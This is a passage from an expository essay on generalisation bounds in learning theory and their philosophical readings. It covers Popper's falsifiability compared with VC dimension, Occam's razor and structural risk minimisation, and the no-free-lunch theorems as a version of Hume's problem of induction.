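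These replies justify studying the bounds, but someone who only wants to know a finished network's error rate should use a held-out test.

### Limits on tight bounds

Gastpar and co-authors proved limits on how tight generalisation bounds can be in the overparameterised setting, where a network can fit far more labellings than the sample can rule out. For example, suppose each of 100m equally likely inputs is labelled by a coin toss. One learner happens to have all the labels built in and outputs the true rule, so its risk is 0. Another receives m examples, keeps their labels and fills in the rest with new coin tosses, so its average risk is at least 0.495.

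Both learners have zero training error and produce pairs of sample and rule with exactly the same distribution. A bound calculated from the sample and the rule alone therefore has the same distribution for both learners. If it is valid for the second learner, it must usually be close to one half or higher, which is far too high for the first.

Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds use only the sample, the learned rule or posterior, and a prior fixed in advance, so this limit applies to them. They can still be useful without being tight on every problem, because they are small when the learned rule has a short description, which a table of coin tosses almost never has. Lotfi and colleagues argue that neural networks can fit random labels but are still biased toward the correct ones. If so, the bounds can be informative on natural data.

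Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, instead bound the gap using the Rényi entropy of the data distribution, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the possible data points. Their bound applies to any learner that ignores the order of its examples, regardless of the model's size. They also prove that, without further assumptions, successful learning needs a number of examples on the order of the exponential of this entropy. For a uniform distribution over N points, that means about N examples. Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so learning from them would require an enormous number of examples, and a realistic guarantee must also assume something about the rule.

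### Why does training find compressible rules?

None of these bounds explains why training leads to a network that has a short description, or to one with many similar networks that work equally well. Dziugaite and Roy proposed that gradient descent finds good solutions only when a large region of nearly equally good ones surrounds them. Their bounds confirm that such regions existed around the networks they trained, but the researchers left open whether gradient descent must lead to such regions.

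Finzi and colleagues get somewhat further by estimating how much information training puts into a language model. For each token, they take the model's loss when the token first appeared in training and subtract the final model's loss on the same token. The sum of these differences is an approximate upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the model. In the Pythia models this bound grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so the information per training token fell as models and data sets grew together. They acknowledge that their argument shows the complexity is low without explaining why. The argument takes the shape of the training curve as given, and a different curve would have led to a different result.

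Li and Xu's bound depends on the number of directions that a network's features use in each layer, multiplied by that layer's width. They observed that training reduces this number, and that in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 it fell to nearly zero in most layers. This helps to explain how a very wide network can behave like a much smaller one. But the bound contains unspecified constants, so it doesn't yet certify an error rate. The reduction is also an experimental finding that nobody has derived from the training procedure.

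## Do these measures capture simplicity or falsifiability?

A class that can fit any labels is like an unfalsifiable theory, as we said earlier. The idea of falsifiability comes from Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959. Popper concluded that a theory compatible with every possible observation is not science, because no observation can count against it. His model scientist was Einstein, who predicted exactly how far starlight would bend passing the sun and was prepared to give up general relativity if astronomers found otherwise. Popper also equated a theory's simplicity with how easily observations could refute it.

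### Two ways to count refutations

Popper compared theories by containment and by dimension. Any observation that refutes "all planets move in ellipses" also refutes "all heavenly bodies move in circles", so by containment the second theory is more falsifiable. A theory's dimension is the largest number d such that no d observations can refute it.

Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, compare this number with the VC dimension. For a class of 0/1 rules, the theory under test is "some rule in this class labels every point correctly". Labelled points refute it if no rule in the class gives them those labels. The two dimensions then differ in one word:

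- Popper's dimension is the largest d such that the class shatters *every* set of d points.
- The VC dimension is the largest d such that the class shatters *some* set of d points.

Half-planes shatter any two points, but three points on a line with the labels 1, 0, 1 refute the class of half-planes, so its Popper dimension is 2. Only with four points does some labelling always refute the class, wherever the points lie, so its VC dimension is 3.

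The gap can be much larger. Three points can lie on a line in any dimension, so half-spaces keep a Popper dimension of 2 however many measurements we take. With 1,000 measurements on each of 500 patients, half-spaces can almost always fit any diagnoses perfectly.

| Class | Popper's dimension | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on a line | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals on a line | 2 | 2 |
| Half-planes | 2 | 3 |
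| Half-spaces, 1,000 measurements | 2 | 1,001 |
| Convex polygons, any number of corners | 2 | infinite |
| Sine rules, positive inputs | at most 3 | infinite |

Popper called sine curves simple, and Corfield and colleagues object that he did not consider how many points it takes to refute them. They add that the sine rules shatter every finite set of points on the line, which is too strong. The rules shatter some set of every size, but no sine rule gives the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels 1, 1, 0 and 1. The labels of 1 and 2 force ω to lie between 0 and π/2, up to a multiple of 2π, and the label of 4 narrows this to between 0 and π/4. Then 3ω lies between 0 and 3π/4, where the sine is positive, so the input 3 gets the label 1. Four well-chosen observations can therefore refute a class that has no generalisation guarantee.

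### Did Popper make a mistake?

One explanation is that Popper's definition was careless. He gave "all planets move in ellipses" a dimension of five, although no ellipse passes through three points on a line, so three observations can refute it. Corfield and colleagues consider repairing the definition by assuming that measurements are never exact. Nobody can then observe three points exactly on a line, and both dimensions of half-planes become 3. But the repair doesn't work for convex polygons. A point labelled 0 well inside a triangle of points labelled 1 refutes them even with some measurement error, so their Popper dimension rises only to 3.

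The other explanation is that Popper had a different kind of learning in mind. Suppose someone proposes that a plane separates men from women by weight, height and waist size, and a researcher has found a woman at 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, and a man at 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm. To refute the proposal, she should look for a woman at 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm, because the man would then lie on a line between the two women, and no plane could separate him from both. A researcher who can choose her observations in this way needs to know the size of the smallest refuting set, whereas a learner who receives a random sample needs a number that holds wherever the points fall. *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension* (2013) discusses this explanation and finds concepts closer to Popper's in query learning, where the learner picks inputs and asks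 for their labels.

The two approaches differ even on what happens when a theory covers more cases. For Popper, a wider domain makes a theory more falsifiable because it can fail in more places. But adding inputs can raise the VC dimension and never lower it, since the class might shatter some of the new sets of inputs.

Corfield and colleagues also point out that Popper had no way to say how far we should trust the predictions of a well-tested theory, such as the date of the next eclipse. They suggest that a generalisation bound might have satisfied him, because it limits a rule's error rate without assigning a probability that the rule is true. But the bound covers only new cases from the same distribution, whereas Popper's scientist deliberately looks for unusual ones.

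### Harman and Kulkarni on reliable methods

Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni brought the theory into the philosophy of induction with *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* credits Harman with introducing philosophers to PAC learning in the lectures behind the book. Harman and Kulkarni ask which inductive methods are reliable. Picking the best-fitting rule from a class is reliable for every distribution exactly when the class has finite VC dimension.

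Counting parameters can understate or overstate the complexity of a class. The sine rules have one parameter, but the bounds give no guarantee for them, while Corfield and colleagues mention support vector machines as classes with very many parameters and a low VC dimension. Harman and Kulkarni therefore call the VC dimension an alternative to simplicity. Vapnik went further and suggested that learning theory should perhaps discard Occam's razor, which he understood as a preference for few parameters.

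Sterkenburg accepts the mathematics but sees no reason to give up the word "simplicity". A class of low VC dimension covers few of the possible labellings, which is one reasonable meaning of "simple". VC dimension is also more stable than a parameter count, which we can change by rewriting a formula. For example, ax and (a + b)x describe the same class of lines, but the first formula has one parameter and the second has two.

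Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008) raise a more serious problem in their review of *Reliable Reasoning*. They object to the book's defence of structural risk minimisation. According to Sterkenburg, the book relies only on consistency, the guarantee that risk approaches the lowest possible value as the sample grows without limit. Consistency is a weak reason to recommend a method, because even the lookup table is consistent when the inputs are whole numbers and the labels contain no noise. The reviewers point to a better defence, the bounds for a given sample size.

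Kevin Kelly has also argued that Occam's razor should help us find the true theory, while these results concern only prediction. And acting on predictions can change the distribution. If a clinic treats everyone it flags, a high blood concentration may stop predicting depression six months later. Sterkenburg replies that these are objections to the scope of learning theory as a whole. That is fair, but it means Harman and Kulkarni's answer covers only prediction in a stable population.

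Another difficulty is that the guarantee describes the method before the data are collected. Once the researcher has a particular rule, "95% confidence" is not the probability that this rule has a low risk. She can reason that either the sample was among the unlucky 5% or the rule's risk is within the margin, and then dismiss the first possibility as too unlikely. The theorem doesn't justify dismissing it, and statisticians have long argued over this step.

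### The same rule in a small class and a large one

Consider the rule that flags everyone who scores at least 10 on the PHQ-9. It belongs to the class that contains only this rule, to the class of 29 cut-offs, and to the class that allows any set of the 28 scores to be flagged. The finite-class bound for 1,000 patients, at δ = 0.05, gives it a different margin in each:

| Class fixed in advance | Number of rules | VC dimension | Margin |
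|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cut-off 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.043 |
| All cut-offs | 29 | 1 | 0.059 |
| Any set of scores | 2^28 | 28 | 0.107 |

Every row has the same rule, with the same risk and training error, but a different class, so complexity in this sense is a property of the class, not of the rule.

Some authors have tried to use description length to argue from small classes to simple rules. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) strings of at most n bits, so a class of rules with short descriptions must be small, but the rules in a small class can still have long descriptions. A thousand rules that each take a million bits to write down get the same margin as a thousand short ones. Judea Pearl wrote in 1978 that simplicity was only incidental to such results and that any equally large set of rules would have done. Daniel Herrmann later described an "anti-Occam" algorithm, which picks from a small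 class of complicated rules and has a parallel guarantee.

Description length also depends on the language, since a rule that is short in one language can be long in another. The description-length bounds for neural networks therefore require the researcher to choose the language before seeing the data. The VC dimension doesn't change when we rewrite the rules in another language, but it can change when we redefine a data point. Treating every two patients as a single observation lowers the VC dimension, but it also lowers the number of observations, so the bound doesn't improve.

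### What the argument for Occam's razor justifies

Sterkenburg presents the learning-theoretic case for Occam's razor as an argument from means to ends. To guarantee that the learned rule will be close to the best in the class, a researcher needs a class of finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. A researcher who wants this guarantee therefore has a reason to keep the class small, without having to assume that the world is simple.

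On its own, this advice would lead to a class with only one rule, which leaves nothing to learn. If depression is associated with concentrations in a middle range, even the best cut-off may be wrong for 30% of patients, so a strong guarantee of finding it is of little use. Intervals would then be the better choice, despite their higher VC dimension. The argument therefore supports preferring small classes only among those that the researcher expects, from what she already knows, to contain a good rule.

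The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected that the theory gives no guidance on which small class to choose. We can trust a good fit only if we picked a small class in advance and, "by good fortune", one of its rules matched the data. Sterkenburg agrees and includes this limit in his conclusion.

Often a researcher knows too little to choose one small class. She can then use structural risk minimisation, which arranges classes in a sequence and penalises rules from the larger ones. The philosopher John Norton argues that such an ordering helps only if it matches the facts about the domain, so "simplicity" merely stands in for those facts. If he is right, the argument for preferring simplicity is circular, because it must assume that the truth is simple.

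In his later paper, Sterkenburg answers by comparing what the researcher stands to gain and lose. Take 100 nested classes with VC dimensions 1 to 100, all with equal weight. Up to a common constant, the margins are

structural risk minimisation, best rule in class n: √( (n + ln 100 + ln(1/δ))/m )

empirical risk minimisation over the largest class: √( (100 + ln(1/δ))/m ).

At δ = 0.05, the first margin, from structural risk minimisation, is 44% smaller than the second if the best rule is in the 25th class, and about 2% larger if the best rule appears only in the 100th. Structural risk minimisation has the smaller margin for each of the first 95 classes, so a researcher who is unsure of her ordering of the classes risks little by using this method.

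A 2% loss doesn't help if the bound for the largest class was already vacuous. Sterkenburg replies that the researcher will usually find out if she was unlucky. If the method picks a rule from an early class, the margin is small, so the training error shows roughly how good the rule is. If it picks one from a late class, the ordering was probably a poor match for the problem. Either way, she knows whether to start again with different classes.

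One step of the argument still lacks a proof. Sterkenburg shows that plain empirical risk minimisation can't provide this kind of guarantee for any class of infinite VC dimension. He takes 2m shattered points and labels them by a fixed rule, with a third of the labels wrong at random. Many points appear only once in the sample, and the learner copies their labels even when they are wrong. With probability above 1/45, its risk exceeds the fixed rule's by at least 1/48, however large m is. This result rules out only one method, and another might achieve similar guarantees without an explicit penalty. Sterkenburg names cross-validation, which compares rules on held-out data, as a possible example.

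The argument also shows only that these guarantees require small classes. Large neural networks often predict well without such guarantees, and Sterkenburg leaves the philosophical consequences to later work.

### No free lunch and Hume's problem

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that we can't justify induction. First, logic alone can't justify it, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. Second, pointing to induction's past success is circular, because that is itself an inductive argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, read the no-free-lunch theorems as versions of the first half of Hume's argument.

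In their simplest example, we predict on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier days. There are eight possible histories of tasty and not tasty mornings, and 128 ways of making the predictions. Each of the 128 makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. David Wolpert, who proved theorems of this kind in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

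That average gives every history the same weight. After two tasty breakfasts, the third is therefore as likely to be bad as good, so the weighting already assumes that the past carries no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to accept this assumption. Without it, we still get the weaker result that any method that uses only the data will fail in some situation where another method succeeds.

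The reply that the real world is regular is open to the second half of Hume's argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead follow the philosopher Elliott Sober, who found a mistake in Hume's reasoning. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. Empirical risk minimisation takes the data and a class of rules as inputs, and the class expresses the assumption made for the problem at hand.

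The method can then be justified relative to the class. With 1,000 patients and the 29 PHQ-9 cut-offs, it finds a cut-off whose risk is within 0.118 of the lowest in the class, with 95% confidence. The opposite method, which picks the cut-off with the most errors, finds one whose risk is within 0.118 of the highest. It makes little sense to call the two methods equally justified given the same class. This reply is harder to apply to deep learning because, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge, the method is difficult to separate from the assumption there.

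The researcher must still justify the choice of class. They may believe that some cut-off works well because earlier studies found one, but those studies made their own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this regress leads back to Hume's original problem.

Every application also assumes that new patients come from the same distribution as the old ones. Sterkenburg notes that this assumption already works as a kind of "uniformity of nature" principle. So researchers still rely on Hume's general principle, even if each chooses a different class. No generalisation bound can justify the assumption, because every bound's proof starts from it.
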